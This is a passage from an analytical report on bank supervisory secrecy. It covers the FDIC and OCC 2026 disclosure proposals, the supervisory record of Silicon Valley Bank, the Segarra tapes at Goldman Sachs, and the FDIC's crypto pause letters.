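The best-known defense of the privilege is a 1992 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, in a case where shareholders sought examination records for a lawsuit. The court called supervision an "iterative process" and reasoned that both examiners and managers would be more guarded if their exchanges could end up in court. That prediction is plausible but hard to test while the exchanges stay secret.

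The bank examination privilege belongs to the agency, so a bank cannot waive it to show a jury a favorable report. Under the OCC's proposal, a bank that receives a subpoena for confidential supervisory information must tell the OCC immediately so the agency can intervene. The bank may hand over the material if a federal court orders disclosure after the OCC has had a chance to object.

### Why a bank can show examiners its lawyers' advice

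Another law helps examiners see documents that a bank would otherwise have good reason to withhold. Suppose a bank asks its lawyers whether one of its loan programs breaks discrimination law. The advice is privileged, so rejected applicants who sue the bank cannot obtain it. But a company that shows privileged advice to an outsider normally loses the privilege against everyone, and most federal appeals courts that have considered the question apply this rule even when the outsider is a government agency. In 2006, one of these courts held that the telephone company Qwest had lost its privilege over papers it had given to federal investigators under confidentiality agreements, so investors suing Qwest could demand them too.

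Congress made an exception for bank supervision later that year. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a bank can give privileged papers to a federal banking agency, a state bank supervisor or a foreign banking authority during supervision and keep the privilege against everyone else, which lawyers call selective waiver. Congress later added the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to the list of recipients.

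The provision removes a bank's best practical reason for refusing to give examiners privileged papers, but it does not require the bank to hand them over. The agencies and bank lawyers have long disagreed about whether examiners can insist on them. Access to these papers matters because legal advice often contains a company's frankest account of its own problems.

The exception applies only to the authorities Congress listed. An AI developer that showed its lawyers' advice to a private evaluator could not rely on the exception, and might have to give the same advice to people who sued it.

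### What a listed bank can tell its investors

A bank with publicly traded shares faces a further conflict, between the secrecy rules and securities law. Securities law requires its regular reports to cover certain topics, including major risks and known trends that are likely to affect its results. Its statements must not be misleading, though it need not announce every important fact immediately. But the secrecy rules forbid the bank to reveal its rating or supervisory findings, which may be the best available evidence about those risks.

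Examiners of the invented bank described earlier concluded that its estimate of withdrawals in a bad week was seriously wrong. The bank cannot tell investors about this finding, but it can publish the size of its uninsured deposits and cash holdings because those are facts about its own business. Its lawyers might also have it warn investors that it expects to hold more cash, which would lower its profits. They would remove any praise of its liquidity management, since that could mislead investors even without mentioning the examiners.

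Banks usually disclose the underlying facts and the consequences for the business, and leave out the supervisor's opinion. This works less well when the consequence itself comes from the supervisor. Banks commonly warn investors that regulators "could" restrict their growth. If the supervisor has already done so in private, "could" is arguably misleading, but saying that it has may reveal confidential supervisory information (CSI). The bank can ask the agency for permission to say more, or it can say that it has no plans to make acquisitions and leave investors to guess why. If the agency later issues a formal order, the order is normally published automatically, which resolves the problem, but investors will have gone without the information for some time.

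Conti-Brown objects that major banks can hide bad news from investors in a way no other listed company can. The OCC acknowledged an "inherent tension" between its rules and securities law. It did not propose a solution, but asked whether banks should be allowed to include some supervisory information in their regular reports to investors.

### The FDIC and OCC proposals

The FDIC and the OCC both propose to let banks share confidential supervisory information with more people without first asking permission. The FDIC had not significantly revised its rules in about 30 years. The OCC thinks its current rules generally put too much weight on confidentiality, and that the threat of criminal penalties has discouraged banks from even asking.

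Neither proposal would let a bank publish a current rating or finding. OBA's *OCC offers new requirements for releasing confidential data* (2026), a trade news item, confused this point by reporting that banks could "publicly share" the information. Under the OCC's text, a bank could publish only statistics or an anonymous anecdote without approval, and the anecdote must not reveal anyone's affairs even when readers combine it with other public information. The OCC's own summary, *Bank Supervision* (2026), likewise refers to disclosure in "limited circumstances".

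The main provisions compare as follows:

| | FDIC, June 2026 | OCC, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General test | Necessary or appropriate for business purposes | Necessary or appropriate for "the efficacy of the supervision process" |
| Affiliates | Yes, normally without a confidentiality agreement | Yes, without a confidentiality agreement |
| Outside lawyers and auditors | Yes, with an agreement | Yes, on the same terms as other service providers |
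| Service providers | Yes, with an agreement | US companies only, with an agreement in which they accept OCC enforcement; the bank keeps a log |
| Candidates for top jobs | After a job offer, with an agreement | During hiring talks, with an agreement and board approval; one candidate at a time |
| Possible merger partners | Up to three in five years, with an agreement; no limit once the banks sign a merger agreement | Up to three per deal, with an agreement, during good-faith negotiations |
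| Majority shareholders | Yes, with an agreement | No separate exception; the agency asked for views |
| Nonprofits and trade associations | No; the agency asked for views | Yes, with an agreement, for anonymous totals or a trade association's advocacy |
| Parent company passing it on | Yes, on the same terms as the bank | No; the agency asked for views |
| Material over 25 years old | The bank may disclose it, unless the FDIC objects or another law forbids it | The OCC will release it on request, unless it has good cause not to |
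| Ownership | The FDIC's property, whoever holds it | The OCC's property when the OCC has it, and otherwise only as far as its rules restrict sharing |
| Criminal penalties | No comparable change | The OCC deletes the reference to section 641, which remains law |

Only the 25-year provisions would open named banks' records to the public. The FDIC would leave the decision mostly to the bank, while the OCC would answer requests from anyone. Under either provision, no records from the 2008 financial crisis would become available before 2033.

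In explaining its proposed rule, the OCC puts the limit on how many potential merger partners a bank may share CSI with at three, while the law firm Simpson Thacher puts it at two. The OCC's reading fits the text better. The rule would let a bank share CSI with a potential partner if it has not already done so with "three or more" others, so a bank that has told two could still tell a third.

For some recipients, the OCC's proposal is stricter than its current rules. Banks can already show confidential supervisory information to their lawyers and auditors, but under the proposal those recipients would first have to agree to OCC regulation and enforcement as if the bank were doing their work itself. Simpson Thacher expects this requirement to be controversial and to make it harder for banks to hire lawyers and auditors. Banks would also have to judge for themselves whether a disclosure qualifies,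 and Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* predicts that the looser rules would require more vigilance.

The nonprofit exception could produce the most new public information. Several banks could give their findings to a university, which could publish totals with the names removed. But the banks would decide whether to take part and who receives their findings. They have more reason to help a trade association collecting examples of unfair findings than a researcher who suspects that examiners are too lenient, so even accurate totals could give a skewed picture of supervision.

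The direct savings would be small. The FDIC receives about 300 requests a year for permission to disclose confidential information and routinely approves many of them. It estimates that its proposal would make about 69 of these requests unnecessary and save banks at least $19,807 a year in paperwork. The stronger argument for the proposal is that it would reduce delays, since a decision can take up to two weeks on average, and make room for useful conversations that banks now avoid because they would have to ask permission.

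Neither proposal appears to be final as of early December 2026. The OCC accepted comments until October 5, and the FDIC moved its deadline to the same day in *Disclosure of Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2026). The Fed does not appear to have proposed a matching change. Its rules already allow sharing with affiliates, but Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* notes that material differences among the three agencies would remain. One agency's permission also does not cover another's information. CSBS, the national organization of state bank regulators, warned the FDIC that banks could mistake state agencies' confidential material for the FDIC's and release it. While the agencies consider letting banks share more, they have also promised to limit what they themselves copy and store, Sanneh reported in July in *Regulators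 tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (2026).

### Conti-Brown's remedies and the agencies' defense

Conti-Brown also objects that confidentiality harms bank customers and historians. Examiners sometimes learn that a bank is hurting its customers, for example by reordering their transactions to collect more fees, and often choose not to disclose it. Some old supervisory records no longer exist, and he says that people destroyed them deliberately so that researchers could not obtain them.

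The first and most extreme of his three proposed remedies is to abolish CSI. That would end the problem for investors, but it would also expose every candid exchange and poor rating while disclosure could still do damage. He does not defend the idea at length.

The second is to publish selected examination materials, such as redacted reports or final ratings, without identifying the bank. He hopes this would inform the public about individual banks as well as the whole system, but it is hard to see how it could do the former while keeping the banks anonymous. An investor learns little from an anonymous rating of 4, and if a report has enough detail to be useful, readers may work out which of the eight largest banks it describes.

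His third remedy is to preserve everything and release it after a delay, as the Fed does with its interest-rate deliberations after five years. He would prefer a delay of years but would accept decades, since the standard when he wrote was "never". The 2026 proposals move in this direction, though with a delay of 25 years. The OCC also asked whether it should publish old ratings and matters requiring attention on its own initiative, and how old they should be. That would be a larger change than answering individual requests, because researchers would not need to know what to ask for.

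The agencies defend secrecy by arguing that disclosure would make banks less candid with examiners and could cause runs. The OCC considers these risks very low after 25 years, when most of the people involved have left and most of the criticisms no longer apply.

The OCC is also concerned that if a buyer could make a merger depend on a bank's rating, examiners might come under pressure to adjust the rating to suit the deal. The proposal therefore forbids merger partners to mention CSI in their contracts. The same concern would apply to published ratings, because examiners might become reluctant to give a low score if they knew it would cut the bank's share price.

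These are good reasons for some secrecy, but they justify protecting different information for different lengths of time. The need for candor is the best reason to protect, perhaps for many years, what a manager told an examiner. It is a weaker reason to hide a final rating, which does not reveal what anyone said. The fear of runs is a strong reason to hide a bank's current rating, but a much weaker one after five or ten years, unless the bank still has the same problem. The agencies could therefore publish ratings long before they released examiners' notes. The fear of a run on a particular bank cannot justify secrecy after that bank has closed, yet under the OCC's proposal an examination report on a failed bank would still be CSI.

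## Silicon Valley Bank: serious findings that stayed secret until the bank failed

Examination reports on failed banks normally stay secret, but the Fed made an exception for Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). California's bank regulator closed SVB on March 10, 2023, after a run by depositors. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, requested a review of the failure, which the Federal Reserve (2023) published that April along with confidential supervisory documents. Outsiders can therefore compare what examiners told the bank in private with what investors and depositors could have known at the time.

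### Growth, bonds and uninsured deposits

SVB served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that fund them. When the start-ups raised money, they deposited much of it at SVB, and the bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, against an average of 41 percent at comparable large banks. Many depositors had the same investors and heard the same rumors.

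SVB put most of the new money into long-term bonds backed by the US government or its agencies. Such bonds are very unlikely to default, but they lose value when interest rates rise, because newer bonds then pay more. SVB's main bond portfolio had a duration of 6.2 years, which means each percentage-point rise in rates cut its value by roughly 6 percent. Rates rose from 0.25 percent in March 2022 to 4.5 percent that December. By the end of the year, SVB's unrealized losses on these bonds had grown to about $15.2 billion, from $1.3 billion a year earlier, and were nearly as large as its $15.5 billion of capital. These figures come from the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

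Accounting rules let SVB keep these bonds on its balance sheet at their original cost as long as it meant to hold them until they matured. It had to disclose its losses on the bonds, but they did not reduce its official capital. If depositors withdrew their money and SVB had to sell the bonds, it would have to take those losses.

### The bank's own model

SVB's managers should have recognized the bank's interest-rate risk from its own model. Banks commonly measure this risk by estimating how a change in rates would affect two things: the next year's interest income and the "economic value of equity", which is the present value of what the bank will receive minus the present value of what it will pay out. SVB's managers concentrated on income, even though the bank had intermittently exceeded its own limits for the longer-term measure since 2017.

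The longer-term measure depends heavily on how long the bank assumes its deposits will stay. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of bonds with a duration of six years and $90 billion of deposits, which leaves $10 billion for its owners. If it assumes the deposits have a duration of two years, a one-point rise in interest rates cuts the value of the bonds by $6 billion and the value of what it owes depositors by $1.8 billion, so the owners' calculated loss is $4.2 billion. If it assumes four years, the value of what it owes falls by $3.6 billion and the calculated loss is only $2.4 billion, even though its bonds and customers are the same.

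In April 2022, SVB began assuming that its deposits would stay longer, citing a consultant's study and its own analysis. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* describes the change as poorly supported. Many of the deposits were recent, and rising rates give customers a reason to move their money. The new assumption temporarily reduced the bank's measured interest-rate risk. Between March and July, the bank also removed its hedges against higher rates because it expected rates to fall.

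SVB fell short of SR 11-7, the guidance on models then in force. It did not back-test this model, and the staff who should have challenged it worked more as collaborators with its users. Internal auditors had found incorrect data in the model as early as December 2020 but lacked the standing to get it fixed.

Examiners saw much of this. In three successive annual examinations, they noticed that the bank had breached its limits, and they responded only with non-binding advisories or spoken observations. SVB told them in January 2022 that it planned to change its deposit assumptions, and they recorded no concern. That July they examined how the bank managed model risk in general and had no findings, though they may not have looked at the interest-rate model.

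Examiners issued a finding on the bank's interest-rate risk model on November 15, 2022, after the bank told them that its interest income was about to fall, when the model had predicted a rise. Their letter rightly called the simulations unreliable, but by then anyone could have seen the error by comparing the model's predictions with the bank's results. They had postponed a full examination of interest-rate risk until 2023, and the bank failed before it took place. The examiners had the access they needed to find the fault much earlier, but for years they assigned one person to interest-rate risk, who in some examinations also had to cover liquidity and model risk within two or three weeks.

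### Ratings and findings

From 2017 to 2021, supervisors gave SVB an overall CAMELS rating of 2, or satisfactory, and rated its liquidity 1. The San Francisco Fed, which supervised the bank with the California regulator, assigned only a small team to it. A scheduling program designed for community banks recommended just 50 hours of work on SVB's liquidity in each of 2019 and 2020, compared with thousands on its loans. In 2020 the Fed, which had classed SVB as low risk, canceled five planned examinations because of the pandemic.

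In February 2021 examiners issued several findings on the bank's technology and told it to expect an enforcement action, which they then dropped. The same year SVB passed $100 billion in assets, which moved it into a program for larger banks with a bigger and more experienced team. On November 2, 2021, after its first major examination, this team issued six findings on liquidity. SVB's stress test relied on comparisons with banks whose depositors were quite different from its own, and the bank had not properly tested whether it could borrow in an emergency.

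On May 31, 2022, the examiners issued three further findings, all urgent: the board of directors was not overseeing risk adequately, the risk-management program was ineffective, and the internal auditors did not challenge management enough. On August 17 supervisors lowered the bank's overall rating to 3, but they lowered its liquidity rating only from 1 to 2, which was still satisfactory. In September the Fed privately restricted the group from expanding into certain financial businesses.

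Meanwhile the bank was failing its own liquidity test. At the end of August it was about $18 billion short of what it would need in a bad month. Supervisors accepted the bank's description of the gap as an "operational" shortfall, but Fed reviewers later concluded that it apparently broke a binding rule and that an urgent finding would have been appropriate. In October SVB changed the assumptions in this test too, which reduced the modeled need by about $8 billion in one place and $5 billion in another. Supervisors knew about the changes and planned to look into them the following year.

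SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review. That count leaves out four findings on consumer protection. The Federal Reserve published the full list, which looks like this when sorted by subject:

| Subject | Open findings | Of these, urgent | Issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, data and outside suppliers | 15 | 7 | June 2019 to January 2023 |
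| Liquidity | 6 | 2 | November 2021 |
| Board, risk management and internal audit | 3 | 3 | May 2022 |
| Lending and capital planning | 3 | 0 | August 2021 and August 2022 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 | 0 | June 2022 |
| Interest-rate model | 1 | 0 | November 2022 |
| Trust services | 1 | 0 | November 2022 |
| Total | 31 | 12 | |

Almost half of the findings concerned technology, data and suppliers, which had little to do with the failure. Only seven directly concerned liquidity or interest rates, the two risks that destroyed the bank. A witness similarly complained to the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners had not prioritized their findings or focused them on the right risks. The six liquidity findings did address the right risk, but the bank had still not fully fixed its emergency funding plan 16 months later.

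Other Fed staff had spotted the danger. In June 2022, analysts in Washington listed SVB among the banks with the largest unrealized losses relative to capital. On February 14, 2023, staff briefed the Fed's governors on rising rates and used SVB as an example. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, the briefing was for information only, and the reviewers could not tell whether any of this analysis had affected the bank's supervision.

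### Why so little happened

The new team considered a much harsher rating for SVB's governance in late 2021. But their predecessors had rated the bank satisfactory only months before, and officials in San Francisco and Washington agreed that they needed more evidence to reverse that rating. They postponed the new rating by six months. SVB was also very profitable, which made its weak controls seem less pressing.

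The need for consensus made the delay worse. The San Francisco Fed had formal authority to set SVB's ratings itself, but in practice it sought agreement from staff at the Board of Governors in Washington, who also graded its work as a supervisor and rated its large-bank program "Strong" for 2022. After the August downgrade, supervisors began drafting a confidential memorandum of understanding that would have required the bank to fix its main problems. Lawyers and officials at several offices had to review it, and some wanted to wait for the results of further examinations. It was still a draft when SVB failed, more than seven months after work on it began.

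Fed reviewers also blamed policy. After Congress relaxed the law in 2018, the Fed raised the threshold for its large-bank program from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, which delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. Supervisors were reluctant to prepare the bank early for the stricter standards because their superiors did not want them to apply those standards before the law required it. Staff also told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. This pressure was not a written policy, so its effect is hard to measure, but staff gave it as the reason for dropping the 2021 enforcement action.

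The inspector general agreed that supervisors should have acted earlier and that the higher threshold weakened supervision while SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. But he put more of the blame on the supervisors, saying the large-bank team concentrated on the bank's processes and paid too little attention to its deteriorating finances. Davis Polk, a law firm that advises banks, stresses that he did not attribute the failure to a less assertive culture under Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles. The Fed's head of supervision nevertheless replied that the inspector general's findings "reinforce" the April review, as quoted by beSpacific, a legal research blog.

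Michelle Bowman, who later succeeded Barr, complained in 2023 that the April review was the work of a single governor and called for an independent review. Her later policy of directing examiners towards material financial risks is broadly in line with the inspector general's diagnosis.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, faulted the Fed's procedures. Its March 2024 report found that supervisors had known of problems at SVB since 2018 without taking enforcement action, and that the Fed's instructions on when to escalate were often unclear. It recommended measurable criteria for escalation. It also asked Congress to consider triggers that would force regulators to act on unsafe practices before a bank's capital declines, according to Reg Report's *Delay in taking early action against failed banks in 23* (2024). The existing triggers depend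 on capital, and SVB's main capital ratio was 12 percent, above its peers' average of 10 percent, because most of its bond losses did not count. GAO had recommended in 2011 that regulators consider other triggers, which they did, but they adopted none (GAO, 2023). A later report added that the Fed had no enforceable rules on corporate governance, which may have made it slower to act against the bank (GAO, 2024).

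The reviewers agree that supervisors were slow to act, but their explanations suggest different remedies. One explanation is that examiners wasted effort on minor problems, which would justify reserving findings for material financial risks, as the agencies have since done. Another is that examiners waited too long for proof. If so, a higher threshold for findings could make the next case worse. The SVB case supports both arguments. In November 2021, supervisors thought the bank had plenty of liquidity and had just given it the top rating. If they had needed to show likely material harm, they might not have issued the six liquidity findings at all.

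### Would publication have helped?

Supervisors could have downgraded SVB sooner, or ordered it to raise more cash, without telling the public. But because the findings were secret, no investor or journalist could ask why a bank with six findings on liquidity still had a satisfactory liquidity rating.

Secrecy also helped keep SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, on the board of directors of the San Francisco Fed. Senior officials considered removing him when they discussed downgrading his bank, but decided against it because his departure might have revealed confidential information and alarmed the market. His seat on the board invited suspicions of regulatory capture, although the inspector general heard no evidence that he had influenced supervision.

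The safest time to publish the findings would have been November 2021. SVB's bond losses were still small, and its share price peaked on November 15, less than two weeks after the liquidity letter. The bank could have sold shares on good terms, bought shorter-term bonds, and kept its hedges. Investors might have pushed it to take these steps if they had read that examiners distrusted its stress test. Publishing only the ratings would have done harm, because depositors would have seen SVB's liquidity rated as strong.

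Investors might not have reacted to the findings even if they had been public. The bank's reliance on uninsured deposits and its growing bond losses were already public. Some traders noticed, and bets against the shares increased from April 2022. But on March 1, 2023, 23 of the 24 analysts who covered the company still rated it "buy" or "hold", and the credit rating agencies had not downgraded it. However, an official judgment that the bank's risk management was ineffective would have been new information, and much easier to understand than a note to the accounts.

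By the second half of 2022, publishing the findings would have been much more dangerous. On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and planned to raise new capital. The bank was trying to repair its finances, but depositors took the announcement as a sign of distress. They withdrew about $42 billion the next day, a quarter of all deposits, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the day after. When Washington Mutual failed in 2008, depositors had taken 16 days to withdraw $19 billion. Even First Republic, hit by the same panic as SVB, took one to two weeks to lose 57 percent of its deposits, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison*.

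A bank cannot reform in response to bad publicity if its depositors leave within two days. SVB could not borrow quickly against its bonds, partly because in 2022 it had not tested its access to the Fed's emergency lending.

Publishing SVB's rating of 3 in August 2022 might only have lowered its share price. The shares fell by almost 30 percent after a disappointing earnings call that October, and depositors mostly stayed. The run in March 2023 also had other causes, including the announcement on March 8 that Silvergate, another troubled bank, would close. The risk of a run was greater by late 2022, because SVB's unrealized losses had exceeded its capital in the third quarter. A run then would probably have destroyed the bank a few months sooner, without making the failure much cheaper than the estimated $16.1 billion it cost the FDIC's insurance fund.

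SVB's case alone cannot settle whether supervisors should publish their findings, but economists have studied supervisors that did. Publishing the liquidity findings early might have helped SVB, while publishing them late would more likely have started the run. But supervisors were least worried in 2021, when publishing would have been safest.

The collapse of Credit Suisse the same month shows that publishing a supervisor's findings may not be enough. FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, had known for years about serious weaknesses in the bank's risk management and had repeatedly taken enforcement action. It made several of its conclusions public, including one in February 2023 on the bank's dealings with the failed finance company Greensill. Credit Suisse still did not fix its problems in time, and after customers withdrew large sums, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take it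 over. FINMA later asked for stronger powers, including the ability to fine banks.

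## Leniency and overreach behind closed doors: the New York Fed and the FDIC

The Fed chose to publish its supervisors' work on SVB, but outsiders more often learn how supervisors behaved only through a leak or a lawsuit. An examiner's secret recordings suggest that the New York Fed was too reluctant to challenge Goldman Sachs. Letters that the FDIC released after a lawsuit raise the concern that it overreached. Its officials had privately told banks to stop offering or planning crypto services and often left them waiting for an answer.

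### The Beim report

After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, wanted to know why its supervisors had missed so much. In 2009 he asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, to investigate. Beim could question anyone about anything, on condition that the results stayed secret. The news organization ProPublica later told the story with the radio program This American Life.

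In his report, Beim blamed the New York Fed's culture. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, and managers sought consensus through so many layers of review that findings lost much of their force. Many staff thought supervisors deferred too much to banks. One supervisor told Beim that he "saw the capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job. Senior officials asked Beim to delete the remark, and he refused.

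Beim also found too much secrecy inside the New York Fed. Risk specialists complained that the teams assigned to each bank acted as gatekeepers and protected "their" bank from scrutiny. He recommended hiring outspoken experts, even if some proved disruptive, and grading staff on their willingness to contradict their managers.

Beim says his team held nothing back because the report was to remain internal. This supports the agencies' argument that people are franker in private. But secrecy also meant that nobody outside could ask what Dudley had done about the report. According to Beim, Dudley thanked him and never raised it with him again, though the New York Fed says it has taken steps to adopt his recommendations. In 2011, a commission that Congress had created to investigate the crisis released the report among hundreds of other documents, and almost nobody noticed it.

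### An examiner's recordings at Goldman Sachs

In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience helping banks comply with rules, as one of the new experts it was stationing inside the largest banks. It placed her at Goldman Sachs. Worried by what she saw, she bought a small recorder and taped about 46 hours of meetings before her boss fired her in May 2012.

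Many of the recordings concern Goldman's deal with the Spanish bank Banco Santander. Goldman told its supervisors about the deal on a Friday afternoon in January 2012, and it closed that Sunday. European banks were under orders to hold more capital, and Santander reduced the amount it needed by transferring some shares in its Brazilian subsidiary to Goldman, which would return them after a few years. Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman, put Goldman's fee at $40 million. He considered the deal "legal but shady" because it made Santander look healthier than it might be.

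Segarra found a clause in the deal that seemed to require a "no objection" from the New York Fed. When the team asked about it, a Goldman executive answered that the clause was there for Goldman's benefit, and the examiners moved on. One examiner later worried that pushing too hard might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future. Supervisors defend secrecy with much the same argument, that banks must feel free to talk. Here it became a reason to go easy on a bank, although the law already required Goldman to answer the Fed's questions. The team discussed sending Goldman a letter of concern, which the bank would be free to ignore. It is unclear from the recordings whether the team sent one.

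This is weaker evidence of capture than it may seem. The New York Fed's general counsel had warned Silva against claiming powers that the Fed did not have, and a supervisor who could block any lawful deal he disliked would pose a different danger. Segarra also found Silva's objections vague. She wanted to check whether Goldman had looked into the parties as the Fed's guidance on money laundering recommended. That check might have given the team firmer grounds to act, but when she raised it in a meeting, the others ignored her.

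Segarra's dismissal followed a dispute about how Goldman handled conflicts of interest, which she examined for almost seven months. Fed guidance called for a firm-wide policy for assessing, controlling and monitoring conflicts. One Goldman executive had told examiners that there was "no one policy per se", and the executive responsible for conflicts acknowledged that the bank had not defined what counted as a conflict. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no such policy. In April 2012, specialists stationed at other banks heard her evidence and agreed that Goldman fell short, according to Segarra and another examiner who was there.

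In May a member of the Goldman team pointed out that the code of conduct on the bank's website had a section on conflicts of interest. Silva and his deputy then spent 40 minutes trying to change Segarra's mind. Silva asked why they couldn't say that Goldman had "basic pieces of a policy" and had to improve it dramatically. Segarra would not change her conclusion, but she offered to let her superiors overrule her once she had submitted it. A week later Silva fired her, telling her that the New York Fed had lost confidence in her ability not to substitute her own judgment for everyone else's.

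They were partly arguing about what counts as a policy, since a few paragraphs in a code of conduct could be called one. Segarra was probably right on the substance. Two compliance experts who knew the Fed's guidance told ProPublica that the code would not satisfy it. Goldman maintained that it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts and that Segarra was "just plain wrong".

The reason for her dismissal is harder to judge. The New York Fed attributes it entirely to her performance. Some colleagues found her abrasive, and she sometimes interrupts people on the recordings. But three months before she lost her job, her manager praised her work and knowledge. He criticized her for being too "conclusory" and advised her to get a consensus before using the word "definitely". Beim had warned in his report that seeking consensus weakened findings.

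Segarra, one party to the dispute, made the recordings and chose what to tape. The secrecy rules also made it harder for the other side to reply. Silva declined to comment, citing Segarra's lawsuit and the ban on disclosing supervisory information.

Segarra sued the New York Fed for retaliation. A judge dismissed the case in 2014 without deciding whether she had been right, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2015. The statute she relied on protects employees who report possible violations of a law or regulation, and the Fed's guidance on conflicts was neither. An examiner therefore has little protection under that statute if her superiors want her to drop a finding that rests on guidance.

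The publicity had quick effects. Goldman changed its conflicts policy. ProPublica reported that the Federal Reserve Board announced a review of whether senior officials were hearing examiners' views, and that Dudley had to defend the New York Fed's supervision before skeptical senators. Senator Sherrod Brown, quoted in ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*, thought the recordings confirmed that regulators were "too cozy" with the industry.

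### A leak to Goldman

Some information withheld from the public did reach Goldman. In 2014 the bank hired a former New York Fed examiner to help it advise other banks. One of its clients was a bank he had supervised. A former colleague still at the New York Fed gave him confidential documents, and he shared confidential information about the client with others at Goldman. When Goldman discovered this, it fired him and told the regulators. He and his former colleague pleaded guilty to misdemeanor theft of government property, the offense the OCC now wants to stop citing in its secrecy rules.

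New York State's financial regulator fined Goldman $50 million in 2015. The Federal Reserve fined it $36.3 million more in 2016, after finding that Goldman staff had been using confidential supervisory information (CSI) in presentations to clients and prospective clients since at least 2012. Supervisors' private opinions of a bank are valuable to a firm that wants to sell it advice. The bank's own shareholders could not lawfully get these opinions, but a firm that hired former examiners had staff who knew whom to ask. We cannot infer from these cases how often such leaks happen, because outsiders hear only about those that someone detects.

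### The FDIC's crypto letters

In the early 2020s some banks began planning crypto services, such as letting customers buy Bitcoin through the bank's app. On April 7, 2022 the FDIC publicly asked the banks it supervises to notify it of any such plans, and promised feedback "in a timely manner". It also sent some of them private letters asking them to wait. Paul Grewal, chief legal officer of the crypto exchange Coinbase, cited one of these "pause letters" in testimony to a House hearing. Grewal (2025) dates the letter to March 11, 2022, almost four weeks before the public request.

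One example is a letter of October 21, 2022, which the FDIC (2025) later released with the bank's name removed. The bank had first described its plan for a Bitcoin service to FDIC staff in May 2021. It gave them an update and more documents in spring 2022, and reported in August that it had begun testing. In October the FDIC asked for more information and began an examination. In the letter, the regional director in San Francisco then asked the bank not to offer the service until the FDIC had finished its review. She didn't say when the review would end, and reminded the bank that it could not disclose the letter.

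The letter was formally only a request, so the FDIC did not need an enforcement order, which it would normally have had to publish. But few banks would ignore a request from the agency that rates them. When another bank asked the FDIC to approve its plans, the agency replied that its procedure did not provide for a "non-objection", the usual way for a supervisor to tell a bank that it may go ahead. It asked the bank to wait for feedback before proceeding.

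The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Strategies Related to Crypto-Asset Risks* (2023) found that the agency had sent banks pause letters between March 2022 and May 2023 without setting itself a deadline for responding or defining when a review was over. By August 2023, the FDIC had still not given some of the banks any feedback or completed an assessment of how serious the risks of crypto were. It accepted the inspector general's two recommendations, to plan that assessment and to clarify its review process.

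Outsiders could read these criticisms but could not judge how widespread the problem was. The FDIC knew of 96 banks that were interested or involved in crypto, but its senior management had the number of pause letters removed from the published report. The redactions cite Exemption 8, FOIA's exemption for examination records.

Coinbase sought the letters through a research firm, History Associates, which requested them under FOIA and sued the FDIC in June 2024. The court docket, which Coinbase publishes, shows that the agency was reluctant to release them. In November Judge Ana Reyes ordered the FDIC to produce redacted copies of 23 letters. After reading four of the originals, she saw an apparent lack of good faith in the redactions and told the agency it could not "blanket redact everything that is not an article or preposition".

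The FDIC released fuller versions in January 2025, along with two letters it had not produced before, bringing the total to 25 letters to 24 institutions. The next month Travis Hill, who had become acting chairman after the change of administration, released 175 more documents just before a court deadline. In March the agency reduced its redactions again and told the plaintiff's lawyers that it had finished searching for pause letters, according to correspondence published by the FDIC. The two sides were still arguing about other parts of the case in November 2025.

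Critics thought the documents proved that the FDIC had been trying to keep banks out of crypto. Grewal, quoted by Banking Dive, called the letters "a coordinated effort to stop a wide variety of crypto activity". In a statement published by the FDIC (2025), Hill described repeated requests for information, months of silence and orders to pause, after which the vast majority of banks "simply stopped trying". Both men had reasons to read the letters this way, since Coinbase profits from crypto and Hill had long criticized the policy he was now replacing. But the inspector general, who had no such stake and reported while Hill's predecessor still ran the agency, also found open-ended delays.

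The FDIC had reasonable grounds for caution. It feared that customers of crypto companies might suddenly withdraw their deposits and that trouble at one crypto company might spread to others. The total value of crypto assets fell from $3 trillion in November 2021 to $1.2 trillion in April 2023, and FTX, one of the largest exchanges, filed for bankruptcy three weeks after the letter of October 21. Some critics accused regulators of also pressing banks to close crypto companies' ordinary accounts. The letters don't support that accusation. *FDIC 'Pause' Letters Focused On Banks' Crypto Activity* (Keely, 2025) reported that the FDIC paused crypto products but did not scrutinize banks' decisions to provide traditional services to crypto customers. The letters can't rule the accusation out, though, because they would not show pressure applied only in conversation.

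Caution could justify a pause, but it was a poor reason to leave banks waiting indefinitely. The usual reasons for secrecy were also weak. Few depositors would leave a bank because its Bitcoin service was on hold, and the FDIC could have published the letters without the banks' names, as it eventually did. Each bank knew about its own letter but could not lawfully compare it with another bank's. The two dozen private requests had much the same effect as a public policy, but nobody outside the agency could see the pattern or object to it.

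The law did not change between the inspector general's report and these releases. The FDIC released the pause letters before Hill took over, after a judge ordered it to. Its new leaders chose to release the 175 further documents, which was more than they thought FOIA required. The FDIC's *2026 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) credits Hill's commitment to transparency and lists ten more records on crypto supervision posted between March 2025 and March 2026. Officials have less reason to publish evidence of their own mistakes than of a predecessor's. Hill was exposing a predecessor's policy, much as Michael Barr's review of SVB blamed policies adopted before he took office.

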